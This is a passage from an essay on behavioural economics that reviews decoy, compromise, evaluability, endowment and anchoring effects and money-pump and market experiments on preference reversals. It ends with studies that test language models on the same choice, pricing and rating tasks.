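E costs more than B but is better, so it isn't clearly inferior. In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) predicted that B would still gain on A, arguing that people who can't tell which option would suit them best choose the one they can best justify. If a shopper doesn't know whether price or quality should count for more, the middle beer is a safe choice. A decoy provides a different kind of reason, because A is better than C regardless of anyone's tastes.

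In Simonson's experiments, products tended to gain share when they became the compromise option, as predicted. The compromise and attraction effects tended to be stronger among people who expected to justify their decisions to others.

According to Davis-Stober and colleagues, the compromise effect is consistent with random utility when researchers define it as the middle option's gain relative to the other original option. Suppose a store sells a cheap beer, A, and a better one, B, then adds E, which is better and more expensive than both. The effect occurs if E takes a larger fraction of A's buyers than of B's. Stable tastes could produce this only if enough people ranked E first, A second and B last, because if everyone who prefers E would choose B over A, E can take sales only from B. That ranking seems unlikely when the options differ in price and quality.

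### Where the attraction effect fails

By 2014 the attraction effect was a staple of marketing courses, but nearly all the experiments described the options with numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, tried to produce it with things people could see or taste. In one of their 38 studies, people tasted cherry Kool-Aid and grape Kool-Aid, and some also tasted a watered-down grape. Under the attraction effect, the watery drink should have made normal grape more popular, but normal grape's share fell from 53% to 39%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

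| How the options were presented | Comparisons | Significant attraction effects |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 5 | 4 |
| Numbers plus a picture or verbal description | 5 | 2 |
| At least one attribute tasted, touched, pictured or described without numbers | 27 | 0 |

They also varied the presentation while keeping the options the same. People chose between a 73% chance of $12 and a 28% chance of $33, and the decoy was a 28% chance of $30. When the odds appeared as numbers, the decoy raised the share choosing the $33 gamble from 21% to 37%. When the odds appeared as the shaded part of a wheel, the share rose only from 34% to 35%. The shares with the decoy were almost the same in both versions, but without it, the wheel made the riskier gamble more attractive. So the wheel may have changed how people judged the odds as well as how they used the decoy.

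A well-known example also failed to replicate. In an earlier study of 59 business students, adding a print-only magazine subscription at the same price as print plus web raised the share choosing the combination from 43% to 72%. When Frederick and colleagues offered the same choices to picnickers, the share went from 26% to 23%. About 9% of the picnickers chose the print-only subscription, so some may not have seen it as inferior.

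Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, tried to produce the effect 91 times across 23 kinds of product and found 11 reliable effects. Given the statistical power of their studies, they should have found significantly more. Pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions substantially reduced the effect. In one test, people chose between Coca-Cola and Sprite, with an off-brand version of one of them as the decoy.

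The discoverers of the effect replied in *Let's Be Honest About the Attraction Effect* (2014) that it is weak when people face familiar choices or already know what they like. For example, someone who prefers Sprite has no reason to care about an inferior cola. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) formalizes this idea in a model where decoys distort the choice between two options only when those options are hard to compare. This would explain many of the failures. If the reply is right, people construct their preferences when a choice is difficult and unfamiliar, but the attraction effect shows little about routine purchases.

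Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) committed to their methods and analyses before collecting data for *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*. They had 2,293 people choose among apartments, cars, laptops, walking shoes, highlighters and paper towels, and varied the order of the options, the layout, and whether the ratings appeared as numbers or bar graphs. The attraction effect was significant in 23 of 24 conditions, including all but one of those with bar graphs. The effect therefore doesn't require digits, but a bar graph still shows exactly how much better one option is than another, which a photograph of a hotel room does not.

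These results also don't establish that regularity fails. Hasan and colleagues excluded choices of the decoy, calculated the target's share of the remaining choices, and counted any share above 50% as an attraction effect. In the weakest condition the share was 54.4%. If 10% of people had picked the decoy, which is within the usual range, the target's share of all choices would have been 49%. That is no higher than the average of 50% expected without a decoy, since each option served as the target about half the time.

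Decoys clearly shift how people compare the two original options, at least when people can read the attributes off a scale. The evidence that decoys also raise the target's absolute share, which random utility forbids, is narrower. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found robust effects on the relative shares of the original options, but attraction and compromise only weakly affected the absolute shares. An earlier meta-analysis by Heath and Chatterjee (1995), *Asymmetric Decoy Effects on Lower-Quality Versus Higher-Quality Brands*, found that decoys violated regularity, by raising the target's absolute share, only when the target was the higher-quality brand.

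The shift seems to be small in shops. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, analyzed 3.6 million wine purchases from a British supermarket chain. They took pairs of popular wines, one cheaper and one better rated, and compared days and stores where the other wines on sale were, on average, inferior to one wine in the pair. Preference shifted toward that wine by roughly 1%. The study was observational, so other differences between stores could account for some of the shift.

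### Judging options alone or side by side

A comparison can matter even when no one adds a decoy. In joint evaluation people judge several options side by side, and in separate evaluation they judge one at a time. Christopher Hsee's *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996) describes an experiment in which people imagined shopping for a used music dictionary with $10 to $50 to spend. Some saw both dictionaries, and others saw only one. They then said how much they would pay:

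| Dictionary | Entries | Condition | Average price, side by side | Average price, alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10,000 | Like new | $19 | $24 |
| Second | 20,000 | Torn cover, otherwise like new | $27 | $20 |

Hsee explains the reversal by arguing that some attributes are hard to judge in isolation. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so the number has little influence on the price they would pay until they can compare it with another dictionary's, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad. In terms of the contingent weighting model, the tradeoff weight on entries is low in separate evaluation and high in joint evaluation. Hsee tested this explanation with CD players that differed in an obscure measure of sound distortion. When he told people the best and worst values on the market, the reversal disappeared.

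A good defense of stable preferences is that a shopper who sees the second dictionary learns what dictionaries usually contain. Someone with a fixed value for each thousand useful entries, but no idea how many to expect, could reasonably change the price she would pay after learning this. The CD player result fits this explanation as well as it fits Hsee's, because it shows that information removes the reversal.

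Hsee's *Less Is Better* (1998) describes an experiment in which people said how much they would pay for dinnerware. Those who saw only a set of 24 intact pieces offered about $33. Those who saw only a larger set, with the same 24 pieces plus seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones, offered about $23. People who saw both sets offered slightly more for the larger one. Those who judged the larger set alone knew how many pieces were intact, so a lack of information doesn't easily explain their lower offers. They seem to have judged the set partly by how complete it was.

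Independent teams have reproduced this kind of result. For *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), dozens of laboratories repeated another experiment from Hsee's 1998 paper and found an effect about as large as the original. People who saw only an expensive scarf rated the gift as more generous than people who saw only a cheap coat did, although the coat cost more.

### What people ask and what they offer

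Ownership can also change the price people put on something. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave coffee mugs to a random half of a class of 44 Cornell students and let them trade with the others. If ownership didn't affect how much students valued the mugs, about half of the 22 mugs should have changed hands. In each of four rounds, between one and four did. The typical owner wanted $5.25 for a mug, while the typical buyer would pay at most $2.25 to $2.75. When the same students traded tokens with cash values set by the experimenters, the number of trades was close to the prediction, so a general failure to understand trading doesn't seem to explain the mug owners' reluctance.

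Standard theory allows a small gap, because a person who is given a mug is slightly richer than one who isn't. To rule this out, the researchers added a third group in a later experiment. These choosers had no mug and decided, at each of a series of prices, whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. If w is a person's wealth, the lowest price a that a seller will accept and the sum c that a chooser finds equal to a mug satisfy

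Seller: u(w + a, no mug) = u(w, mug)

Chooser: u(w + c, no mug) = u(w, mug)

Sellers and choosers faced the same final outcomes, the item or the money, so they should have valued the item equally. Yet the median seller asked for $7.12, while the median chooser was indifferent between the item and $3.12. Choosers behaved like buyers, who offered $2.87.

Kahneman and his colleagues attributed the gap between buying and selling prices to loss aversion, meaning that people feel the loss of a mug more strongly than the gain of one. That explanation doesn't require people to construct their preferences. Someone could have stable preferences about gains and losses, measured from what they already own, and still set different prices for the two. The result is evidence against stored values for final outcomes, such as owning a mug, but not against all stored preferences.

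In *The Willingness to Pay–Willingness to Accept Gap*, Plott and Zeiler (2005) argued that the experimental procedure was responsible for the gap. People know from haggling that sellers should start high and buyers low, and they may do the same in an experiment where it can only lose them money. Plott and Zeiler trained participants in the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, ran paid practice rounds and kept answers anonymous. The gap for mugs disappeared under these conditions but returned with procedures like those of the earlier studies.

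The argument was weakest on the lotteries used in the practice rounds. Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) repeated the experiment and again found no gap for mugs, but lottery sellers still asked significantly more than buyers offered, despite the same training. Plott and Zeiler replied that the lottery rounds were part of the training and couldn't be used to test for a gap. Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015) subtitled their paper *A Failed Replication of Plott and Zeiler*.

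The gap between selling and buying prices is common in the wider literature. *A New Meta-Analysis on the WTP/WTA Disparity* (Tunçel and Hammitt, 2014) combined 338 comparisons from 76 studies, in which selling prices averaged about three times buying prices. The gap was smaller for ordinary goods than for things people rarely buy, such as environmental improvements, and it may also be smaller among experienced traders. Participants' misunderstanding of the procedures probably explains part of the gap, especially for mugs, but the lottery results suggest that it doesn't explain all of it.

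### Starting from an arbitrary number

*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) tested whether a meaningless number could affect the prices people would pay. Fifty-five business students wrote down the last two digits of their social security numbers as a price in dollars. For each of six products, they said whether they would pay that price, then named the most they would pay. Some of them bought products according to these answers, so the prices had consequences.

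Here are the average prices for four of the products, from students with the lowest and highest digits:

| Last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 to 19 | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| 80 to 99 | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

Students with high digits offered about three times as much for each product as students with low digits. But nearly everyone offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for the rare wine than for the average one. Both groups offered about 1.35 times as much for the rare wine as for the average wine. Ariely and his colleagues called this pattern coherent arbitrariness, because an arbitrary number set the general level of prices but the prices stayed in a sensible order.

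They found the same pattern with an unpleasant noise, which has no market price for people to remember. Some students first considered whether they would listen to it again for 10 cents, and others considered 50 cents. They all then named the lowest payments they would accept for listening for various lengths of time. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, compared with about 40 for those who had considered 10 cents. Both groups wanted more money for longer noises.

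Attempts to replicate the anchoring effect have had mixed results. Bergman, Ellingsen and colleagues (2010), in *Anchoring and Cognitive Ability*, again found that a random number influenced prices, though less among people who scored higher on a cognitive test. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found very weak effects for everyday goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated the noise experiment in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* and found an effect that was smaller than in the original and not statistically significant. The threefold differences of 2003 are therefore a poor guide to how far a random number usually moves prices. People probably have at least a rough idea of what a keyboard is worth, which limits how much an anchor can change the price they give.

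The experiment still exposes a gap in what tests of consistency can detect. Suppose a person's stated price for x is

price(x) = k × r(x)

where r(x) is how good x seems relative to other products and k is a general price level. If the first number she considers sets k, every later price will rise or fall with it. But k cancels out whenever someone compares two of her prices. She will rank the products correctly, keep them in sensible proportion and ask more for a longer noise, whether k came from a stored value or from the digits of her social security number. Her orderly answers are good evidence that r is stable, but they say nothing about k. To find out whether k is arbitrary, an experimenter has to vary the starting number at random and see whether the prices move with it.

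## Markets that make inconsistency expensive

In most of the experiments described so far, contradictory answers cost people almost nothing. Harrison calculated in 1994 that participants in Reilly's experiment lost an average of 0.64 cents per decision through inconsistency. Braga shows that the true cost could easily have been four times as high, which is still less than three cents. Other economists raised the cost to dollars to see whether people would become consistent.

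### How the pump works

The woman with the two bets would lose $4 to a dealer who traded at her stated prices. Suppose a man also prefers the P-bet, but his prices are closer together, at $7 for the P-bet and $9 for the $-bet. The same three trades work on him:

| Trade | Why he agrees | His cash so far | What he holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| He buys the $-bet for $9 | He values it at $9 | −$9 | $-bet |
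| He swaps it for the P-bet | He prefers the P-bet | −$9 | P-bet |
| He sells the P-bet for $7 | He values it at $7 | −$2 | Nothing |

He is $2 poorer and never had a chance to win anything. The dealer can then start again. Each cycle costs the man the gap between his two prices, so he loses less if he narrows the gap, even if he keeps contradicting himself. The size of reversals therefore matters as well as their frequency.

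He could stop the losses altogether by cutting his price for the $-bet to $7, raising his price for the P-bet to $9, or deciding that he prefers the $-bet after all. Any of these would work, so the end of his losses doesn't show which of his original answers was wrong.

### Experimenters as dealers

Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985), in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, tested a money pump in the laboratory. Participants chose between the bets in each of six pairs and priced all twelve bets, then repeated both tasks. In one group, the experimenter ran the pump once, with real money, on every pair where a participant's choice and prices conflicted. These participants started with $7 and knew only that the experimenter could make any trade that fitted their answers. A second group faced no pump. Because people may not be willing to buy at their selling price, some participants in each group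 priced the bets under a different procedure, with much the same results.

| | Reversals per person, first run | Reversals per person, second run | Average price gap in a reversal, first run | Average price gap in a reversal, second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pump | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Pump | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |

After a single pass through the pump, reversals fell by about a third and the price gap by nearly half. Without the pump, reversals fell by only a ninth and the gap by slightly under a third. But the group that faced the pump started with more reversals, and the two groups finished almost level. The evidence that the pump reduced reversals therefore depends on that group's unusually inconsistent first run. The smaller gaps suggest that people adjusted their prices, although some may have changed their choices too. The second run had the same penalty as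 the first, so it couldn't show what people would do without one.

Chu and Chu (1990), in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, kept only the money pump. The experiment used three pairs of bets. The 83 participants saw one pair at a time, said which bet they preferred, and named a "fair" price for each. Anyone who gave conflicting answers lost real money in the pump and then answered again about the same pair until their answers were consistent.

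On the first pair of bets, 29 people contradicted themselves, and they stopped after an average of 1.7 rounds of losses. The number of people who contradicted themselves fell to 16 on the second pair and 7 on the third. What they learned carried over to new bets. Of the 40 participants who had been through the pump before the third pair, only one gave conflicting answers to it, compared with six of the 43 who had not.

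However, the new bets carried the same penalty, and nobody in this experiment played a bet, so participants had no reason to think about how much they wanted either one. They could do just as well by ranking the bets arbitrarily and pricing them in the same order. The count of reversals also doesn't distinguish a changed choice from a changed price.

Cherry, Crocker and Shogren (2003), in *Rationality spillovers*, imposed market-like discipline on contradictions in one setting and tested whether people also became more consistent in another, where contradictions had no penalty. Reversals declined there as well, even when the choices were hypothetical and the lotteries offered environmental experiences, such as seeing a grizzly bear. They declined because people lowered the values they stated. According to Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007), in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between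 Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept*, the main effect was on the $-bet.

That fits the 1990 finding that most reversals involve an overpriced $-bet. But people may have learned to be wary of long shots in general rather than to price bets correctly. Loomes and colleagues report that in a later experiment, Cherry and Shogren (2007) found the pump also tended to lower the prices people put on other low-probability lotteries, outside any reversal task. Such wariness will make people contradict themselves less often, whether or not their new prices are closer to what the bets are worth to them.

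Cherry and Shogren also got these effects by teaching people about the pump with hypothetical examples, without taking any money from them. Harrison doubled the expected cost of misstating a price by halving the range of the random offers, but reversals stayed about as common. Braga attributes this to people not noticing that kind of cost. Seeing the contradiction seems to matter more than the expected loss, at least for sums this small.

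### Auctions without a pump

Few people meet a dealer like this in ordinary life. Loomes and colleagues point out that outside the laboratory, transparent money pumps are mostly found in confidence tricks. A better test of everyday markets is whether people become consistent just from trading repeatedly and seeing the results.

Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, put people in groups of five and had them bid to sell a bet. The lowest bidder sold it at the second-lowest price, and the other four played it. The researchers auctioned each bet five times in a row, then asked participants to choose between the two bets in the pair. For auctions with real incentives, the percentages in Braga's review imply these counts out of 60 choices:

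| | Prices from the first auction | Prices from the fifth auction |
|---|---|---|
| Chose P-bet, priced $-bet higher | 27 | 10 |
| Chose $-bet, priced P-bet higher | 2 | 8 |
| All contradictions | 29 | 18 |

Each person chose only once per pair, so the whole change came from prices. The usual reversals fell by almost two thirds, and the lopsided pattern disappeared. But the opposite reversals became four times as common, and 30% of the choices still conflicted with the prices, so a dealer could still have made money from the people who made them.

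Repetition alone doesn't seem to explain the change. Another group priced each bet five times under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, and its reversals still all ran in the usual direction, although it made only 20 choices. Braga offers an explanation that gives the market no special role. Each time, four of the five people in an auction played the bet, and they often saw the $-bet lose. To play as often under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure, a person would have had to ask $8 for bets worth less than $4 on average. The amount a bet could lose influenced people's later bids in the auctions but not their first ones.

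Loomes and colleagues ran auctions in which nobody played a bet until the end. Their 175 students traded in groups of five or seven, and the median bid set the price. The $-bet gave a 19% chance of £18, and the P-bet an 81% chance of £4. After six rounds, reversals were as common as before:

| | Usual reversals, round 1 | Usual reversals, round 6 | Opposite reversals, round 1 | Opposite reversals, round 6 |
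|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices | 49 | 42 | 10 | 19 |
| Buying prices | 39 | 41 | 10 | 12 |

The same auctions nearly closed the gap between buying and selling market prices, which fell from £1.65 to £0.20 for the $-bet. The students had therefore learned something from trading, but their prices still didn't agree with their choices.

Braga and Starmer (2005), in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis*, distinguish learning how an institution works from learning what one values. A seller who pads her price out of habit can discover in an auction that she loses good sales by doing so. If she instead starts from the £18 prize and adjusts too little for the odds, she cannot discover the mistake in the same way, because the market price contains no information about which bet she would choose.

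Watching bets win and lose may provide that warning. In *The Role of Pre-play Learning in Understanding and Eliminating the Preference Reversal*, Kim and Hoffman (2015) found that letting people watch lotteries being played before they made any decisions removed the reversals without a money pump. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* similarly found that stable preferences with random errors could account for people's answers when the experimenters played the gambles out, even without paying anyone, but not when the gambles were purely hypothetical.

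### Discovering a preference or drifting toward a price

These last results fit the discovered preference hypothesis, which the economist Charles Plott proposed in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). According to this hypothesis, people have stable preferences but need practice and feedback to act on them. At first their behavior may be erratic or even systematically irrational, and the classic reversal is a mistake they make at this stage. With experience they learn to handle the task, and later they learn to anticipate how rational other people will be.

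Loomes, Starmer and Sugden proposed an alternative, the shaping hypothesis. People who arrive with only a vague idea of what something is worth to them move their valuations toward the prices they see, even when those prices carry no useful information. Tufano (2008), in *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, gives a simple version:

next bid = last bid + θ × (market price − last bid)

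Here θ is between 0 and 1 and sets how far people move their prices toward the market price each round. The woman who chose the P-bet asked $7 for it and $11 for the $-bet. If the market price is $5 for the $-bet and $7 for the P-bet in every round, and θ is one half, her price for the $-bet falls to $8 after one round and $6.50 after two, while her price for the P-bet stays at $7. After the second round her prices agree with her choice, although she has learned nothing about either bet.

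Something like this could have happened in Cox and Grether's auctions. The second-lowest bid is low by design, and especially low for $-bets because people's valuations of them vary so much. Cox and Grether did find that participants' bids followed earlier market prices.

Changing the auction rule should distinguish the two hypotheses, because the rule affects the price people see but not what the good is worth to them. Knetsch, Tang and Thaler tried this in 2001 with coffee mugs and groups of ten. When the second-best bid set the price, buyers' offers rose and sellers' demands fell over successive rounds. When the ninth-best bid set it, buyers' offers fell and sellers' demands rose. This pattern is hard to explain if people were discovering what a mug was worth to them.

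Tufano looked for the same drift without changing the rule. He randomly assigned 200 people to 32 small markets, where they stated how much they would have to be paid to drink 60 ml of vinegar mixed with Lucozade, a soft drink. The median bid set the price, and people who had bid less drank the mixture on the spot. In the first round, the market a person was in explained 17% of the variation in bids, about what chance would produce. By the sixth round, it explained 57%. Bids had converged within each market, but on different prices across markets. Random assignment gave every market the same expected mix of tastes, so average bids should have stayed similar if people had been discovering stable preferences.

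In real markets, shaping can be hard to distinguish from learning, because a trader who corrects a mistake may also move her bid toward the market price. Suppose a bet is worth $5 to a seller who asks $9. If the market price is $7, she misses a good sale and has reason to lower her price toward $5. Doing so also moves it toward $7. If the market price is $4 or $10, her mistake costs her nothing.

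Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, used this fact to separate the two forces. They exposed some of their 204 participants to prices so favorable or unfavorable that errors had no cost, and valuations still drifted toward those prices. When errors became costly again, the drift sometimes weakened but did not disappear. Isoni and colleagues conclude that people have underlying preferences of some kind, but irrelevant prices can have a lasting influence on them.

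The evidence for shaping, the tendency of people's bids to follow market prices, is mixed. Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, found little sign of it but strong evidence that people cut their bids after bad outcomes. A moderate amount of trading eliminated the usual reversals, but further trading produced the opposite kind.

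This is hard to reconcile with the discovered preference hypothesis, because someone who has found the right price should stop cutting it. It also suggests that an experiment's result may depend on when the researchers stop, since people who look consistent at that point could become inconsistent again after a few more rounds.

### Experienced traders

Laboratory participants get an hour of practice at most, whereas dealers in real markets may have years. In 2003, the economist John List reported that among sports card traders, the gap between buying and selling prices was smallest for the most experienced. List and Millimet (2004), in *The Market*, found considerable evidence that market experience makes people more rational. However, inconsistent traders may lose money and leave, which would make the remaining traders look as though they had learned.

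Experience didn't remove every anomaly. In 2002 List found that even professional card dealers were prone to a "more is less" effect, similar to the dinnerware result in which people offered less for a larger set. The money pump might not work here, because a dealer who judges one set at a time never has to state a choice that conflicts with his prices.

In 1994 Peter Bohm found little sign of the usual pattern when payments were real, even without a money pump or repetition. He offered finance students a choice between 1,000 Swedish kronor in three months and 1,200 in fifteen months. When the claims were hypothetical, between 62% and 81% of those who chose the earlier payment valued the later one more highly, depending on the group. Among 32 students who bid for real claims, the share was only 15%, and the opposite contradiction was about as common. Familiarity with finance didn't prevent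 reversals when the claims were hypothetical, but Bohm didn't test whether real money alone would prevent them in people unfamiliar with finance. The group bidding for real claims was also small, and these students gave buying prices, which had produced fewer reversals than selling prices in the 1971 experiments.

Even if someone's choices stay consistent, she may not have discovered a preference she already had. *Preference Discovery* models people as learning their tastes through experience. Their choices become more consistent with a stable ranking, but that ranking may not match their actual tastes, and the mismatch can last a lifetime. This is most likely with things they rarely encounter or expect to dislike, because they seldom try them.

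A money pump can't correct that kind of mistake, because it takes money only from people whose preferences are inconsistent. Suppose the man who lost $2 becomes so cautious that he asks $3.50 for the P-bet and $3 for the $-bet. His prices now agree with his choice, so the dealer can no longer take him around the cycle. But if the P-bet is worth $7 to him, he loses $3.50 by selling it at that price, which is more than he lost to the pump.

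## Language models given the human experiments

People in those market experiments used what they learned in one trade in the next. A language model normally starts each session with no memory of the last, so an experimenter can ask it to choose between two bets in one session and to price them in another, without the first answer affecting the second. The experimenter can also ask the same question many times to see how much the model's answers vary by chance.

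### Choosing and pricing bets

In 2026 a researcher preregistered an experiment that gave the classic reversal task to four models: Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. The task had 28 pairs of a P-bet and a $-bet, plus eight pairs in which one bet was plainly better. For each pair, the models answered three questions in separate sessions: which bet they preferred, what they would sell the first bet for, and what they would sell the second for. The researcher asked each question ten times in each of three formats, at both the lowest and highest reasoning setting, which controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. The experiment used 25,920 calls in total.

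Because no session contained both a choice and a price, the researcher compared shares of answers. Let p be the share of a model's choices that went to the P-bet, and q the chance that it priced the P-bet higher, with a tie counting as half. The inconsistency rate is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

The first term is the usual human reversal, and the second is the opposite one. Suppose a model chooses the P-bet 80% of the time. It prices the $-bet higher 60% of the time, the P-bet higher 30% of the time, and the two equally 10% of the time. Then p is 0.8, q is 0.35, and the inconsistency rate is 0.52 + 0.07, or 59%.

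A model that answered at random would score about 50%, so the rate means little by itself. The researcher therefore added a lower bound, |p − q|, which is the disagreement left over when the choices and prices are matched as favorably as possible. In the example it is 45%. These are the averages for the main format, which gave probabilities as decimals:

| Reasoning setting | Chose P-bet, priced $-bet higher | Chose $-bet, priced P-bet higher | Inconsistency rate | Lower bound |
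|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 38.9% | 9.5% | 48.4% | 34.2% |
| Highest | 25.4% | 5.3% | 30.7% | 27.1% |

At both settings, most inconsistencies went in the same direction as in humans. More reasoning reduced inconsistency in every model, most in Claude and least in GPT-5.5. But the lower bound fell by less than half as much as the rate, so much of the improvement came from steadier answers rather than closer agreement between choices and prices.

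The lower bound is a little too high. With only ten samples per question, p and q will differ by chance, and even a model that answered at random would show a bound of roughly 16%. The gap between the two kinds of reversal is a safer measure, because chance differences in one direction cancel those in the other. That gap was 29.4 points at the lowest setting and 20.1 at the highest, compared with 39.4 among the students who priced imaginary bets in 1971.

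Several simple explanations look unlikely. The models rarely contradicted themselves on the eight pairs in which one bet was plainly better, so they could compare gambles when there was no trade-off between probability and payoff. The two bets appeared in each order equally often, no model refused outright, and only nine answers were unreadable. Answers were about ten times longer at the highest setting, which might have improved consistency, but Gemini became more consistent without writing longer answers.

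Comparing answers from separate calls is a bigger weakness. When Lichtenstein and Slovic found a reversal, one person had given both answers. A model might take a cautious approach in one session and a bold one in the next, yet be consistent within each. Asking for the choice and both prices in a single session, in varying order, would test whether reversals also occur within a session. Comparing answers from different people would have made little difference to the 1971 results. Pairing the students' choices and prices at random gives about 45% reversals in the usual direction and 6% in the opposite direction, compared with the actual figures of 42.5% and 3.1%.

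The scoring of ties could also inflate the rate. Some of the pairs had nearly equal expected values. Suppose a model prices both bets in such a pair at $8 and always breaks the tie by choosing the safer one. It hasn't contradicted itself, because someone who is indifferent may choose either. Yet p is 1 and q is 0.5, so the formula gives an inconsistency rate of 50%, all of it in the direction humans show. The researcher treated prices within 25 cents of each other as ties, which makes this more likely. The plainly better bets can't reveal the problem, because a model that prices them sensibly won't produce ties. Ties don't explain the whole rate, since the models often did price the $-bet higher after choosing the P-bet, but they make the reported figure hard to trust.

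The lower bound also does not rule out unequal noise, the explanation that O'Donoghue and colleagues raised for people. A model that always chose the P-bet but priced it higher only 70% of the time would have a lower bound of 30%, even though most of its prices agreed with its choices. The experiment is good evidence that a model's choices and prices often disagree, and in the same direction as people's. It is weaker evidence that the models hold two different stable rankings, as people seemed to in Loomes and Pogrebna's experiments.

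### Rating gains and losses

How a model values money also depends on whether it sees one amount or many. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked ten models how it would feel to win or lose between £0.20 and £12, on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). They treat the answers as a record of what models report when asked, and make no claim that models feel anything. They fitted the ratings with curves of the form

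rating = β × amount^ρ

where β is the rating of £1 and ρ sets how quickly ratings grow. If ρ is 1, a prize ten times as large gets a rating ten times as high. If ρ is 0.2, it gets a rating only 1.6 times as high.

When each amount came in its own session, all nine of the post-trained models produced sharply curved ratings, with ρ between 0.01 and 0.37. Some models gave nearly the same rating to any win at all. The standard estimate for people, which comes from their choices, is much closer to a straight line, at 0.88. Two of the models, GPT-5-nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated the amounts with their own earlier ratings in view, and then all together in one list. They repeated the task with percentage moves in the price of a stock:

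| What the model saw | ρ for winning or losing pounds | ρ for stock moves |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome alone | 0.16 to 0.20 | 0.26 to 0.43 |
| One outcome, with its earlier ratings | 0.34 to 0.56 | 0.52 to 0.68 |
| All outcomes together | 0.87 to 0.98 | 0.98 to 0.99 |

Marks and Vollberg conclude that the models construct a valuation when asked instead of retrieving it from a fixed function. This resembles Hsee's results with separate and joint evaluation, and the same defense of stable values applies. A prompt that shows only a £2 win doesn't indicate whether the largest prize in the study is £12 or £12,000, so the model has to guess how much of the scale to use. Rating a list of outcomes also changes the format of the answer, which might by itself lead a model to spread its ratings evenly. In the condition with earlier ratings, the format stayed the same and the curves straightened only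 partly.

Eight of the nine post-trained models rated a win more strongly than an equal loss, and uncertainty about the range can't explain this. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lopsided. It rated wins of £6 to £12 at about +50 and equal losses at about −25, and it rated wins of up to £2 at +38 and equal losses at −10. People given the same kind of task rate gains and losses about equally strongly, but when they make choices, they weigh losses roughly twice as heavily as gains.

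However, those human participants rated one amount after another and could remember their earlier answers, so it is fairer to compare them with models that could see their own earlier answers. In that condition, the models differed much less clearly from people. GPT-5-nano rated a £1 gain more strongly than a £1 loss, but above about £10 it rated losses more strongly. Kimi showed no significant difference between gains and losses of money, and neither model showed one for stock moves. When Kimi rated all the amounts of money together, it gave slightly more weight to losses.

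The tenth model was a base model, Llama 3.1 405B. It rated a £5 win at about +41 and a £5 loss at about −32, and its ratings were just as sharply curved, so post-training probably isn't the only source of these patterns. Marks and Vollberg call this result preliminary because they tested only one base model, in an earlier round with slightly different wording.

The models' choices showed little sign of either human loss aversion or the bias toward gains. Loss-aversion estimates for the nine post-trained models ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, compared with about 2 for people, who weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain. Five of the nine followed expected value closely, accepting at least 94% of the gambles that were worth more on average than the alternative and at most 10% of those worth less. The other four followed it less closely, and GPT-4o-mini accepted more than half of the gambles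 that were worth less.

When the gamble and the alternative had the same expected value, eight of the nine models took the gamble only 11% to 38% of the time. This tendency could produce false reversals in the experiment with P-bets and $-bets if the models there also chose the safer option when expected values were equal.

### Adding a decoy

The first tests of decoys on models are now mostly of historical interest. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as a recruiter for six kinds of job. The prompt stated that two qualifications were equally important, and the candidates for a nursing job looked like this:

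| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
|---|---|---|
| A (target) | 3 years | 6 years |
| B (competitor) | 6 years | 3 years |
| C (decoy) | 2 years | 5 years |

Adding the decoy, C, made both models more likely to pick A. Similar decoys had the same effect for every job, except when GPT-4 was choosing a mechanical engineer. That exception disappeared when the decoy had the same degree as the target. Both models also strongly favored certain positions or letters, so Valkanova and Yordanov averaged the results over all six orders of the candidates. Warning the models about decoys didn't remove the effect.

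The experiments measured candidate A's share of all choices, including choices of the decoy. A rise in that share when the decoy was added violates regularity. Many human experiments on decoys failed to establish such a violation. GPT-4 also showed signs of the compromise effect, favoring a candidate whose qualifications fell between those of the other two.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared people with models imitating them. Each participant's "digital twin" was GPT-4.1 given that person's answers to more than 500 questions. Then 501 people and their twins chose among printers, televisions and phone plans, described by price and quality. The products were new, so the models couldn't have seen them in training.

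People showed the attraction effect, but the twins did not. Neither group showed the compromise effect overall, although people who took longer to answer did. The twins showed the reverse, choosing the target less often when a third option made it the compromise.

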